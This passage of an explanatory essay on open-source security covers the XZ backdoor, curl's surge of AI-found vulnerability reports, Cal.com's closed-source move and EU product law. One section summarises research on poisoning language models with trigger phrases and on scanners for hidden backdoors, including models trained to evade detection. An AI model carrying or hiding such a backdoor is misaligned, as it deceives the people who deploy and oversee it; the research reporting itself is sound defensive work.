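Freund works at Microsoft on the database PostgreSQL and had no connection with XZ. He was measuring a very small difference in the database's speed, which required an otherwise idle computer, when he noticed that SSH kept using the processor. In *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (Freund, 2024), his public warning of 29 March, he reported that a failed login took 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3. He measured this delay after his investigation had begun and used it to tell whether the backdoor was active, though the popular version of the story says the delay started the investigation.

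He first suspected that someone had tampered with Debian's copy, because the code in the repository did not cause the problem. He then found the cause in the package Jia Tan had released.

Freund had come across the backdoor before. In late February, automated PostgreSQL tests began producing a warning from the same library. He didn't have time to work out why, so he suppressed the warning and hoped the next version would fix it. He isn't sure he would have solved the problem in March if he hadn't remembered the warning.

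Red Hat also saw symptoms when its systems began reporting memory errors on 4 March. Jia Tan published a supposed fix as a distraction, and then a version of the backdoor that no longer caused the errors. Users would normally trust a maintainer to explain such a fault.

### How far it had spread

The compromised versions had been public for about five weeks. CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service of the EU institutions, lists the distributions that included them, mostly test versions, such as the Fedora 40 beta and Debian's testing and unstable branches, or ones that adopt new software quickly, such as openSUSE Tumbleweed and Arch Linux. Arch had not modified SSH in the way the backdoor needed. Ubuntu, Amazon Linux and Red Hat Enterprise Linux, which many companies run on their servers, were not affected. According to AhnLab's *XZ Utils Library Security Update Advisory (CVE-2024-3094)*, Tumbleweed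 users were exposed from 7 to 28 March, but Kali Linux users only from 26 to 29 March.

Red Hat told people to stop using Fedora 40 and Rawhide, Fedora's development version, until they could return to an older release of XZ. Red Hat later wrote that there was no evidence of further tampering on the affected systems, but it reinstalled its own systems anyway.

Jia Tan had been asking distributions to adopt the new versions, and approached Ubuntu on 28 March, the day Freund privately reported the backdoor. If Freund had missed it, the compromised library would probably have reached the stable distribution releases that most servers run. The Intercept (2024) wrote that he had averted a large-scale security catastrophe. Most vacuums and thermostats would not have been affected, because they use different processors from the PCs and servers that the backdoor targeted.

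### What openness did, and what luck did

Jia Tan was able to join the project because it was open to outside contributors. An employer would at least have interviewed them and checked their identity, whereas Collin gave control of widely used software to somebody he knew only through messages. An employee can also turn out to be an attacker, but would usually have to get changes past colleagues.

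Openness also let Freund find the cause within weeks of the first warning. He could rebuild the library many times and compare the package with the repository without asking anyone's permission. If XZ had been closed, he could have reported the slow logins to the company, and Jia Tan might have handled the report. Freund credited Florian Weimer with first isolating the hidden code and Vegard Nossum with writing a script that checks whether a computer is likely to be vulnerable. This fits Raymond's idea that one person finds a problem and another understands it. But the code was public for five weeks, and nobody seems to have found the backdoor by reading it.

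Freund said that his discovery "really required a lot of coincidences", according to The Star's *Why a near-miss cyberattack put US officials and the tech industry on edge* (2024). He happened to need an idle machine, and had turned off a processor feature that would have shortened the bursts of activity. Meanwhile, other developers were already working to remove the indirect link between SSH and XZ to reduce the amount of code exposed to attack. Freund suspects that the attacker, Jia Tan, rushed to finish before the link disappeared, and that the rush made the backdoor slow.

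XZ is weak evidence that open projects usually catch such attacks, because its discovery depended so much on luck. The security researcher Thomas Roccia asked on the podcast how many similar backdoors nobody has detected. Freund was less worried, since few projects give access to so many computers and people had caught several other attempts earlier. Neither could know how many attacks had succeeded. XZ does show that outsiders can trace a backdoor once it causes a visible fault, but a more careful attacker might not have caused one.

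### Defences for code

Some distributions stopped relying on the release package. Arch began building XZ from the repository on 28 March, and the operating system Haiku made a similar change two days later. Building from the repository would have left out the part that activated the backdoor. An attacker could put that part in the repository too, but reviewers would have a better chance of seeing it there.

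Reproducible builds let outsiders check the compiled program. Compiling the same source twice often gives slightly different files, for example because the compiler records the time. If developers remove these differences, anyone can compile the source and confirm that the result is identical to the file a distribution supplies. In 2025, Fedora's developers proposed making at least 99% of its packages reproducible.

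Reproducible builds are a good defence against someone who tampers with the machine that compiles the software. They would have helped less against Jia Tan, because anyone who started from the released package would normally have reproduced the backdoor. One of Jia Tan's early patches fixed an apparent problem with reproducible builds. However, Freund found that the backdoor sometimes vanished when he rebuilt the library, so independent builds might have exposed a mismatch.

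Checking release signatures would not have helped, because Jia Tan signed the compromised packages, according to Collin's statement on Tukaani, the project's website. Signatures are more useful when an attacker impersonates an honest maintainer. In September 2025, attackers used a fake security email to steal the login of a developer who maintained chalk and debug, two very popular JavaScript packages, and published malicious versions. A signing key kept separately from that login could have let users recognise the fakes.

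A closer parallel to XZ came in April 2024. The OpenJS Foundation, which supports JavaScript projects, reported that strangers who had done little work on one of its projects had asked to become maintainers of it. The foundation refused their request.

A rule requiring a second person to approve every release would have stopped Jia Tan from publishing alone. But XZ had only two maintainers, and Collin had accepted help because he was short of time. Reviewers also miss errors. On 28 February 2024, a tiny typo in a change by Jia Tan disabled a security feature, and Collin is recorded as the person who added the change to the repository. Jia Tan could have forged that record, but Collin's later review on Tukaani found no sign of forgery, so Collin probably missed the typo.

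Paying maintainers would give them more time to review code. 404 Media's *The Xz Backdoor Highlights the Vulnerability of Open Source Software* criticises huge technology companies for exploiting software run largely by volunteers. Collin opened a donations account in January 2025, although Finnish fundraising law prevents him from accepting money from people in Finland. Regular pay might have made him less dependent on Jia Tan, but it wouldn't have shown him that such a helpful contributor was dishonest.

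### A backdoor in the weights

After the attack, Collin reviewed the project's changes one by one and published clean releases two months later. A maintainer who discovered that a contributor had tampered with a model could not clean it up this way, because the whole model file would be unreadable, as XZ's test files were.

Suppose a volunteer offers new weights that help a robot vacuum recognise glass doors. The volunteer could also have trained the model to ignore stairs whenever a particular sticker is in view. Tests that didn't include the sticker wouldn't reveal this behaviour.

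An attacker may be able to compromise a model without supplying its weights, by poisoning its training data, which means adding harmful examples to it. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025) is the largest study of poisoning so far. Researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute trained 72 language models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and tried to make each one produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and behave normally otherwise.

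Poisoning the training data with 250 documents worked at every model size, but 100 documents were not enough. The largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and this did not protect them. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1%. For the largest model, that would be 260 million tokens, while the 250 documents contained about 420,000.

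The researchers found the same pattern in fine-tuning, which matters more for volunteer repairs. When they trained an existing model to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger, the attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when they increased the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000.

The study has important limits. Gibberish is a simple behaviour to plant, and Anthropic notes that earlier work found it harder to make models write vulnerable code or ignore their safeguards. Nobody knows whether 250 documents would be enough for much larger models, or for an image model like the vacuum's. The attacker also has to get the documents into the training data. Further training on clean data slowly weakened one of the backdoors, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether any would survive the full training that turns a raw language model into a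 product. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) have since found that hidden behaviour can survive such training and becomes stronger in larger models. However, they tested only models of up to 4 billion weights and mostly used a much larger share of poisoned text.

### Detecting a backdoor in a model

Microsoft (2026) described a scanner that looks for backdoor triggers in open-weight language models without knowing them in advance. Models tend to memorise the examples used to plant a backdoor, so the scanner first gets the model to repeat fragments of its training data. It then tests which fragments make the model ignore the rest of a prompt and give an unusually predictable answer. Part of a trigger is often enough to set off the backdoor, so the scanner doesn't need to find the whole trigger.

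*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner caught 36 of 41 models with a fixed hidden response and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. That is a good result, but 13 models are too few to rule out a false-alarm rate of one in ten. The scanner also works less well when the hidden response varies, and Microsoft has not tried it on models that process images.

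It may also fail if the model hasn't memorised the poisoned examples. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) found only weak evidence of memorisation in a backdoored model that the researchers had trained themselves. The paper instead proposes training a trusted model to imitate the suspect model's internal activity on ordinary prompts. The copy never learns the hidden behaviour, so the two models differ most on prompts that resemble the trigger. A project could use the maker's original model as the trusted one, but its test prompts would have to resemble the trigger fairly closely.

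Software can find some triggers by examining the weights without running the model. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) identified part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors tested on two small language models. The method was less reliable against models trained to evade it. For now, a clean scan makes a backdoor less likely but can't rule one out.

### Proving where a model came from

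Developers can sign weights just as they sign software, and in April 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation released version 1.0 of a tool for doing so. A signature would let an owner confirm that a vacuum's new model came from the project and that nobody had altered it on the way. But if a trusted maintainer added a backdoor before signing the model, the signature would still be genuine, as Jia Tan's signatures on XZ were.

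Some developers also plant a harmless secret trigger in a model as a fingerprint, so they can later recognise copies of it. The fingerprint helps show which model a copy came from, but not what someone has since trained the copy to do. Microsoft warns that its scanner may miss such triggers, even though they work much like backdoors.

The equivalent of a reproducible build would be to repeat the training and get the same weights. For a large language model this costs far too much, and small differences in how chips do arithmetic can change the result. For a small model like the vacuum's, a project could accept only pictures and training scripts from strangers, and the maintainers could check these and train the model themselves. People can look through pictures of glass doors one at a time, but if Souly and colleagues' results also apply to image models, the few bad pictures they miss might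 be enough to poison the model.

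## curl and Cal.com: what open projects do when AI finds the flaws

Nobody seems to have found the XZ backdoor by reading the code, but by 2026 almost anyone could afford AI tools that read far more code than volunteers have time for. In his talk *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (6 October 2026), the Swedish programmer Daniel Stenberg quoted an example from Contrast Security. An AI scan of a business application with 1.8 million lines of code cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Having a security engineer spend half an hour reviewing each one would cost $128,000, not including any fixes.

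Stenberg leads curl, an open-source program for transferring data. The project has responded to the new tools by doing more of its security work in public. Cal.com, an online scheduling company, responded in April 2026 by closing its main source code, which had been open for five years.

### From false reports to accurate ones

Other programs can include curl as a library, called libcurl, to download and upload data. In *The pressure* (2026), Stenberg puts the number of installations at perhaps 30 billion, including in cars, televisions, printers and kitchen equipment.

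curl used to run a bug bounty, which paid people who reported vulnerabilities. During 2025 it received more and more AI-written reports of flaws that didn't exist. Stenberg's talk dissects an example that names a function curl doesn't have and describes a crash that never happened. His newsletter, *Daniel's week* of 20 December 2025, mentions 12 reports in one week through HackerOne, a website for reporting flaws privately. The team confirmed none of them. curl stopped paying for reports on 1 February 2026.

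The false reports almost disappeared that spring, and a much larger number of accurate ones replaced them. Ending the payments may have deterred people who wanted quick money, but better AI probably did more to improve the reports. In *ignore the slop* (2026), Stenberg writes that curl had received hundreds of reports within a few months, and that every one involved AI to some extent.

In September 2025, curl received three or four reports a week, according to *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (2025). By late May 2026 it was receiving more than one a day, four to five times the rate of 2024. According to his newsletter of 18 May 2026, 18 reports arrived within 24 hours that month, as many as in two months two years earlier. For several days in October, curl received about ten a day, according to the issue of 24 October 2026. These figures count reports rather than flaws, and people who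 run the same tools often report the same flaw.

In April, Stenberg wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that about 15 or 16% of reports to curl described a real vulnerability, a share at least as high as before AI. Roughly another 43% described an ordinary bug, so nearly 60% of the reports pointed to something worth fixing. He expected curl to publish close to 50 vulnerabilities in 2026, but by November the project had confirmed 81.

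### The work behind each report

When a report arrives, someone on the security team has to reproduce the problem and decide whether an attacker could use it. If so, the team agrees on how severe the flaw is, writes a patch, works out which versions are affected and publishes an advisory. The flaw also gets a CVE number, which identifies it in a public catalogue of vulnerabilities. Stenberg says in his talk that each issue takes hours to days of work, that good reports take longer than bad ones, and that the fix is usually quick once the team has confirmed the problem. Most of the work is therefore in judging the report, which takes people who know the program well.

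One batch of findings shows what this involves. In late October 2026 curl joined OSS Scanner, a service from Anthropic that uses AI to check important open-source projects. On 5 November the service sent 45 supposed vulnerabilities in a single email. Stenberg gives the team's verdicts in *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026):

| Verdict | Findings |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability, all of low severity | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
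| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

The wrong finding had the problem backwards, and its proposed patch would have created the vulnerability it described. Still, 41 of the 45 identified something to fix, and the team dealt with all but 11 of those within two weeks. Some proposed patches were almost exactly right, but more often a person had to work through a long report and write the fix.

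Stenberg also noticed that AI tends to find bugs that no user has run into. A scanner therefore doesn't replace the varied users in Raymond's argument. It might find a way to crash a robot vacuum's mapping program, but somebody still has to use the vacuum in a home to discover that it drives into glass doors.

In September Luna Tong, a researcher at Anthropic, used the scanner to find the first high-severity vulnerability in curl in three years. If curl was uploading a file to a malicious server, the server could break off the transfer in a way that made curl keep using memory it had already released. The server could then fill that memory with its own data and get curl to run an attacker's code. Stenberg thinks a successful attack would be very difficult and most attempts would only crash the program.

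The team confirmed this flaw within hours on 15 September. It cut two weeks from its release schedule and published the fix on 14 October, keeping the details private until then. Even in an urgent case, users waited 29 days for a fixed version.

By summer curl's maintainers were so tired that they refused all vulnerability reports in July, except those from customers with paid support contracts. Stenberg called it possibly the project's best decision in a long time, though he could not yet tell whether attackers had benefited. He had thought worried companies might buy contracts to get help during the break, but none did. The strain may be harder on projects with less money. Mbed TLS, a library widely used to encrypt connections in small devices, announced that its existing maintainers would stop work in April 2027, according to the newsletter of 16 October 2026.

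### Why curl moved more of the work into public

Most projects keep a reported vulnerability private until they have released a fix. Since 26 October 2026, curl has done this only for flaws of high or critical severity. Anyone who finds a less severe flaw must report it publicly on GitHub.

*Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026) says that the flood of reports was the only reason for the change. Stenberg doesn't expect each report to take less work in public, but he hopes more people will share the work. Outsiders can help judge the report and check the patch. Researchers using AI already check the code around every newly announced fix for similar mistakes, and he would rather they did so before the release than after.

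Attackers can read the same page, and ordinary users get the fix only with the next release, which may be weeks away. Stenberg admits that this gives attackers slightly more time and says he sees no way to avoid it. The change is small, because curl was already putting fixes for minor flaws into its public code as soon as they were ready. An attacker who watched the code could have spotted them, though the new labels make that easier.

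It is too early to tell whether the policy reduces the maintainers' work. People publicly submitted more than 50 reports in the first few weeks, according to the newsletter of 14 November 2026. More people are sending in code, many with help from AI, and 2026 will set a record for the number of contributors. But somebody has to review their changes, and Stenberg suspects that some contributors don't understand what their AI has written. In October curl limited each contributor to two open proposals at a time. On 5 December, four days before the next release, the project had 19 vulnerabilities waiting for publication and had postponed a new batch of 25 findings from Anthropic, according to that day's newsletter.

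### Why Cal.com closed its code

Cal.com lets people book appointments with its users, so it stores their calendars and contacts. In *Cal.com is going closed source. Here's why*, co-founder Bailey Pumfleet gives security as the only reason for closing the code. He argues that finding a way into a program once took a skilled attacker a lot of time, but now anyone can have an AI search open code systematically. He compares publishing the code to "giving attackers the blueprints to the vault". He adds that the new AI security services each find different vulnerabilities, which makes it hard to know what is secure.

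Cal.com still publishes a version called Cal.diy under the permissive MIT licence. Pumfleet says the company's own version now differs considerably, with major rewrites of the parts that handle logins and data. Without those rewrites, closing the code would have achieved little, because attackers could have kept studying the last public copy. Pumfleet hopes the company can return to open source one day.

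Critics mainly reply that hiding code doesn't repair it. One of Stenberg's slides reads, "Going proprietary is no fix". Defenders can use the same AI tools as attackers, and It's FOSS's *Cal.com Goes Close Source* cites AI-assisted testing of the Linux kernel as an example. FOSS Force also doubts that secrecy will work as well as Cal.com expects.

It's FOSS asks whether AI was the real cause or a convenient justification for a business decision. Cal.diy lacks features that organisations pay for, such as team accounts and a single login for all of a company's services. It's FOSS reports that Cal.diy is recommended only for personal use. A competitor can no longer take Cal.com's latest code and sell a similar service.

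AI has made that kind of copying much cheaper. In November somebody published a version of curl that AI agents had rewritten in Rust, another programming language, in a little over three weeks for $8,600. Stenberg points out that the agents could rely on curl's public code, documentation and thousands of tests, and that the original had gained about 200 bug fixes in the meantime. A company that depends on selling one program might worry more about that price than he does.

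Security and commercial reasons both favour closing the code, so we can't tell from the decision which mattered more to Cal.com. None of this proves that the company had a hidden motive.

### When openness helps both sides equally

Ross Anderson, a security researcher at Cambridge, examined the general question in 2002 and explains his result in *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)*.

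Testing usually finds the easiest flaws first, so the remaining ones take longer and longer to find. Under standard assumptions, after t hours of testing, the chance that the next test finds a flaw is about K/t, where K depends on the quality of the original code. Now suppose that closing the code makes every flaw λ times harder to find. An attacker's test is then λ times less likely to succeed. But the defenders' t hours were also worth only t/λ, so more flaws remain for the attacker to find. The chance becomes

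K / (λ × t/λ) = K/t

which is the same as before.

Anderson's model assumes that a system has many independent flaws, that people find them at random, and that fixes arrive as soon as someone finds a flaw. He meant the result to draw attention to how real systems depart from these assumptions, and he did not conclude that openness makes no difference in practice.

A simpler model shows what happens when AI lets both sides search harder. This is an illustration with invented numbers, not an estimate for any real program. A program has N flaws, each of which takes T hours to find on average. Attackers search for a hours and defenders for d hours. The chance that attackers have found a particular flaw is 1 − e^(−a/T), and the chance that defenders have missed it is e^(−d/T). The expected number of flaws that attackers know and defenders don't is therefore

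N(1 − e^(−a/T))e^(−d/T)

Let N be 1 million and T be 1 billion hours. Attackers have searched for 1,000 hours and defenders for 10 million. The last column of the table gives the number of flaws attackers could use if nobody installed the defenders' fixes.

| Effort on both sides | Fixes installed at once | Fixes never installed |
|---|---|---|
| As above | About 1 | About 1 |
| 100 times as much | About 37 | About 100 |
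| 1,000 times as much | About 0.05 | About 1,000 |

If flaws are fixed immediately, the danger rises until the defenders' hours equal T, then falls almost to zero. At the start, defenders have found only 1% of the flaws, so nearly everything attackers discover is new. With 100 times the effort, attackers know about 100 flaws, and defenders have found 63% of them all. With 1,000 times the effort, defenders have found nearly all the flaws.

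It is hard to say where curl is on this path. In May, Stenberg thought new bugs were slowly becoming harder to find, and most of the recent vulnerabilities have been minor. But the October release fixed 24 vulnerabilities, a record for curl.

The model also applies to Cal.com's decision to close its code. Anderson cites an estimate that flaws in mature software are three to five times harder to find without the source code. Cal.com's staff still have the code, so closing it slows only outsiders. If attackers become four times slower, the expected number of dangerous flaws falls to about a quarter. But Cal.com also loses the outsiders who would have found and reported flaws. If they would have contributed x hours, losing them multiplies the number by e^(x/T), which outweighs the gain once x is more than about 1.4 times T. Closing the code can therefore help a company that gets little useful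 help from outside, but a project like curl, which many people and AI tools search for flaws, would lose much more of that help.

The model leaves out that real flaws differ in difficulty and severity, and that programmers add new ones along with new features. Attackers may search only for flaws that give them control, while defenders have to deal with every flaw. The model also treats flaws as independent, but some depend on others. In *Software Security Growth Modeling*, Ozment tested seven similar models on 54 months of vulnerabilities in the operating system OpenBSD, and they were applicable only after he left out the dependent flaws. The researchers who search near each new curl fix exploit the same kind of dependence.

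The most important omission is the delay between finding a flaw and installing its fix. The table's last column shows that a thorough search by defenders doesn't help a user who never receives the resulting fixes. Anderson thought such delays might be the most important issue in network security, because most attacks at the time used published flaws that already had patches.

### From a finding to a working patch

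AI can both find flaws and write patches, which ought to shorten the delay. Keith Hoodlet, who runs a research group at the password company 1Password, helped test how well AI-written patches work in a study called FLAWED, which he describes in Bressers's podcast episode *Half of the AI patches don't work with Keith Hoodlet* (2026). The researchers chose six very serious vulnerabilities less than two months old, so that the models were unlikely to have seen the real fixes in training. About half of the AI-written patches didn't work.

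Six flaws are too few to give a precise failure rate, and the project began in May, so newer models may do better. But a patch that looks right and isn't, which the team called a "fix-like artifact", can be worse than no patch, because people stop worrying about the flaw.

Microsoft and its subsidiary GitHub tried adding human checks before reports reached the maintainers. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes how the pilot reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 private reports for six open-source projects. *開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗* (商傳媒, 2026) reports that GitHub's staff removed duplicates, then seven Microsoft researchers confirmed each problem and worked out a solution, spending about two days on each project. A maintainer of the image program ImageMagick said that it normally took 30 minutes to an hour just to understand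 a report, and that the pilot's reports were much quicker to deal with.

By 15 November the six projects had fixed 55 of the 99 flaws, but only 14 of the fixes were in a released version. The other 41 were in the projects' code but had not reached ordinary users. A maintainer of Netty, a networking library, said that fixing vulnerabilities had replaced finding them as the bottleneck, because fixes depended on the maintainers' limited time.

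Two other programmes report a similar gap. *Lessons from 59 Linux Kernel Bug Reports* (Zhang, 2026) describes AI-assisted work at Microsoft on the core of Linux, and the security company Trail of Bits publishes a running count for 70 projects.

| Programme | Reported | Fixed in the project's code | In a released version |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub's pilot | 99 | 55 | 14 |
| Microsoft, Linux kernel | 59 | 38 | Not given |
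| Trail of Bits | 2,036 | 466 | Not given |

The rows aren't strictly comparable. Trail of Bits counts every report, including those closed on review. Projects had adopted fixes for about 23% of the reports it filed, and another 213 proposed fixes were waiting for a decision. All three counts were taken before the work was finished, so the shares should rise.

### From the patch to the user

Developers of open projects can patch a flaw and still leave it in the versions people use, because they normally repair the newest code first and then have to copy the repair to older versions. They call this backporting. Roi Nisimi of Orca Security searched for repairs that developers had never copied. In Bressers's *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi* (2026), he says he has found thousands, including some for serious flaws in popular projects.

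The developers usually knew they were fixing a vulnerability, and their notes often gave the number of the security advisory. But only they know which old versions they still support, and small teams rarely automate copying fixes to those versions. An attacker can read the public history, see what was wrong and exploit it in the latest release. Here openness helps attackers more than defenders, because the defenders have found the flaw but not delivered the fix.

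AI speeds up this kind of attack too. Nisimi agrees with a remark he read that attackers can now exploit a vulnerability before defenders know it has a CVE number. Attackers could be as quick as the researchers who, according to Stenberg, search each new curl fix for related mistakes within moments of its announcement.

curl does the backporting itself. For people who don't want to change to the newest version, it keeps three older versions patched. The October release needed 55 separate patches for these, and the December one needs 43. This is the kind of work for which a small project may not have time.

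Users then have to install the release, but hurrying is risky. Anderson noted that it can be rational to wait, because a patch may stop an important system from working. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. CrowdStrike had sent it to customers all at once instead of in stages, so few of them could learn from the first failures. Hurrying is a greater risk for an insulin pump, where a bad patch could be dangerous, than for a television, where it would be an annoyance.

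### Proofs instead of searches

Searching for flaws can't prove that a program has none, but a mathematical proof can rule out a whole class of them. A computer can check every step of the proof. Such proofs used to take an enormous amount of work. Verifying seL4, a small operating system kernel, took 20 person-years.

AI could reduce the work of producing such proofs enough to make them practical for ordinary open-source libraries. For example, a proof might show that a test program built from a library cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size.

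A proof that a flaw doesn't exist could favour defenders in a way that scanning does not, because attackers gain nothing from it. Users don't have to trust the AI that wrote the proof, because a separate program checks it. With open code, they can also confirm that the proof applies to the version they run.

But a proof covers only the properties somebody has stated. Stenberg estimates that a language that prevents memory errors would have avoided 14 of curl's 81 vulnerabilities in 2026, and proofs about memory would presumably have caught much the same ones. The other 67 were different kinds of mistakes, and to rule them out, somebody would have to write down precisely what curl should do in each case. Likewise, a proof that a vacuum's camera software can't crash wouldn't show whether its model recognises glass.

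A device also needs the proven version of the software to benefit from a proof. If an AI fixes a bug in a library and then proves the library safe, a thermostat running last year's copy still has the bug.

### What secrecy still protects

A maker that keeps its source code private still sells the compiled program inside every device. Decompiling that program, which means recovering readable source code from it, used to take experts a very long time, so secrecy gave real protection.

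By October 2026 hobbyists were using AI to rebuild the source code of commercial video games, work that had taken volunteer teams years. The task suits AI agents because an agent can compile its reconstruction, compare the result with the original and keep correcting the differences without asking a person. The same method should work for a robot vacuum's firmware if somebody can copy it from the device and find a suitable compiler. An attacker may not need the complete source code, since one usable flaw is enough.

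In Anderson's terms, AI is reducing λ, the extra difficulty of finding flaws without the source. If closed code was once four times harder to search and is now only slightly harder, a device maker gets much less security from keeping it secret. Nobody seems to have measured the current λ for firmware. Some makers also encrypt their firmware, so an AI can't search it for flaws unless it is decrypted first.

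A device maker that cites Cal.com as a reason for secrecy would be citing a company that can keep its code secret more easily and fix flaws faster. Cal.com's main program runs on the company's own servers, so outsiders have no compiled copy to work from and can only send requests and study the answers. The company can also install a fix for all its customers as soon as one is ready.

Decompilation could also help repairers. An AI could have rebuilt the Nest thermostat's program and shown Kociemba which messages the thermostat exchanged with Google's server. But rebuilt code lacks the programmers' explanations, and publishing it may infringe the maker's copyright. The rebuilt code also doesn't contain the maker's signing key, so a locked device would still refuse the repaired version.

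### Devices that rarely get updates

IT staff at a large US power company once asked Stenberg to update a copy of libcurl that their scanner had identified as vulnerable. He had to refuse because another application had installed the file. Only whoever built that copy could replace it safely, since the wrong version would probably crash the application.

When curl publishes a fix, the maker of a television or vacuum that uses curl has to notice it, build new firmware, test it, sign it and send it out. A maker that uses an old version of curl may be able to take a ready-made patch, but it still has to do the rest. After support ends, nobody does this work, and the device may keep the flaw described in each new curl advisory for as long as it is used.

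Most of these flaws matter little on a device that contacts only its maker's server. Exploiting the serious one from September requires curl to upload data to a malicious server with a valid certificate, and the maker's server, while it is still running, is neither malicious nor easy to imitate. But if the maker closed and let its web address expire, an attacker could register the address, obtain a valid certificate and exploit any old device that connected and still had the flaw.

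The last column of the table applies to such a device, because attackers keep learning about its flaws and no fixes arrive. Keeping the maker's own code secret slows attackers somewhat, but it does nothing about flaws in libcurl or Linux, whose code is public. An owner who can install new firmware could replace the old libcurl if somebody has the build scripts and is willing to prepare and test a version for that model. AI makes it easier to prepare that version, but curl's experience suggests that a few tired volunteers would still have to check it.

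## European law: who answers for a repaired device

Makers have mostly decided whether an old vacuum gets the latest curl patch. Two laws that the European Union adopted on 23 October 2024 will change this for devices sold in Europe. The Cyber Resilience Act requires makers to fix vulnerabilities for years after the sale. The new Product Liability Directive determines who must pay when a defective product, including software, injures someone. Both laws can also apply to people who modify a device that someone else made.

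### Security patches for at least five years

The Act, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847* (2024), covers hardware and software that can connect to another device or a network. It also covers a maker's remote server if the product needs that server for one of its functions, such as letting owners control a thermostat by phone. Medical devices and cars have their own cybersecurity rules.

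Most of the Act applies from 11 December 2027. From then on, a maker must set a support period for each new product, during which it fixes vulnerabilities and provides free security updates. The period must be at least five years, unless people will use the product for less time. A maker that expects its vacuums to last eight years should support them for eight. The maker must also tell buyers when support ends. Few of the product web pages in the US Federal Trade Commission's 2024 survey gave this date.

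These duties concern cybersecurity. A vacuum that drives into glass doors has a defect but not a vulnerability, so the Act does not require the maker to repair it. The Act also does not seem to require a maker to keep remote control working throughout the support period, as long as the maker deals with the vulnerabilities.

The maker is also responsible for vulnerabilities in the open-source components it uses. If a vacuum maker finds a flaw in libcurl, it has to tell the curl project, fix the flaw in its vacuum and, where applicable, give curl the fix. A report with a working patch would be more useful to curl's maintainers than most reports they receive, though several makers might report the same flaw.

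Since 11 September 2026, the Act has required makers to report severe security incidents, and vulnerabilities that attackers are actively using, to a national response team and the EU's cybersecurity agency. The first warning is due within 24 hours and a fuller one within 72, according to cyberresilienceact.eu's *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026). For a vulnerability, a final report is due within 14 days of a fix. This reporting duty also covers older devices. The rest of the Act does not apply to devices first sold before December 2027 unless someone substantially modifies them later, so it does little for the thermostats and robots already in people's homes.

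### Volunteers and stewards

The Act regulates products supplied in the course of a commercial activity. A volunteer who publishes a program for free has no duties under it, and neither does a person who only contributes code to someone else's project. A donation link does not normally change this, according to *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), the law firm Orrick's summary of the European Commission's guidance. Lasse Collin, who maintains XZ Utils in his spare time and accepts donations, would therefore normally be exempt.

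Software given away for free can still count as commercial if a company uses it to sell other products or services, or requires users to hand over personal data for purposes such as advertising. The company can then have a maker's duties.

Foundations and companies that give sustained support to free software intended for commercial use are "open-source software stewards". They must have a cybersecurity policy, cooperate with the authorities and report some incidents, but they don't have to certify the software as a maker would. An organisation that maintained free firmware only for owners of vacuums that their makers no longer support might not be a steward, because its software would not be intended for commercial use.

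The Commission published a draft of its guidance in March 2026 and the final version on 27 July. The guidance is not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. Authorities will probably still use the guidance to interpret the Act consistently, according to Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026).

### A suggestion to release the source code

Under Recital 61 of the Act, makers that end support "should consider releasing the source code", either to the public or to companies that commit to handling vulnerabilities from then on. A recital explains a law's purpose but creates no duty by itself, and "should consider" would require little even in a binding article. A maker can therefore decide against releasing the code without breaking any rule.

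The recital also mentions only source code, which would not be enough to repair a vacuum's ability to recognize glass. A maker that gives the code to another company may forbid that company from publishing it. Similarly, makers must list the components in their software but don't have to publish the list.

### When software is the defective product

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) covers products that makers place on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that anybody was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the law requires or that the public is entitled to expect. The directive covers injuries, damage to other property and the loss of private data, but not the cost of the defective device itself, so the owner of a vacuum that simply stops working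 has no claim under it.

Software counts as a product, whether it runs on the device or on a remote server. But "the mere source code of software" counts as information, which the directive does not cover. A maker that publishes only source code therefore takes less risk under the directive than one that publishes firmware ready to install. The directive does not mention model weights. They resemble information because they do nothing until a program runs them, but a device uses them directly, so a court might well treat them as part of an AI system.

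Makers can normally avoid liability by proving that the defect probably appeared after they sold the product. They lose this defence if the defect comes from software within their control or a lack of updates needed to keep the product safe. A maker has control if it authorised the software or can still supply updates.

The directive does not itself require anyone to supply updates, and its ten-year limit on claims is longer than the Act's minimum support period. Suppose a maker sells a vacuum in January 2028 and lawfully stops patching it in January 2033. In 2035 an attacker uses an unpatched flaw to make the vacuum injure someone. The maker still has the signing key and could have sent an update, so a court might decide that it was still in control and should have sent one. The maker would answer that the Act had allowed it to stop, and neither text settles which argument should prevail.

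It is also uncertain which missing updates count. Article 11 refers to updates "necessary to maintain safety", which could include a better obstacle-recognition model, but the recital that explains it discusses only cybersecurity. This uncertainty doesn't matter if the vacuum was already defective when the maker sold it.

The directive exempts open-source software that people develop or supply outside a commercial activity. If a company builds such software into a product it sells, the company, not the volunteer, is liable for defects in the software. Volunteers can lose the exemption if they charge for the software or use personal data for anything except improving its security or compatibility. Cody Kociemba was therefore wise to turn off reporting after he unexpectedly received logs from converted Nest thermostats.

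Member states must write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026. If a country is late, an injured person generally can't rely on the directive against a private company, so the new rules may not start everywhere at once. Older products remain under the previous directive, from 1985.

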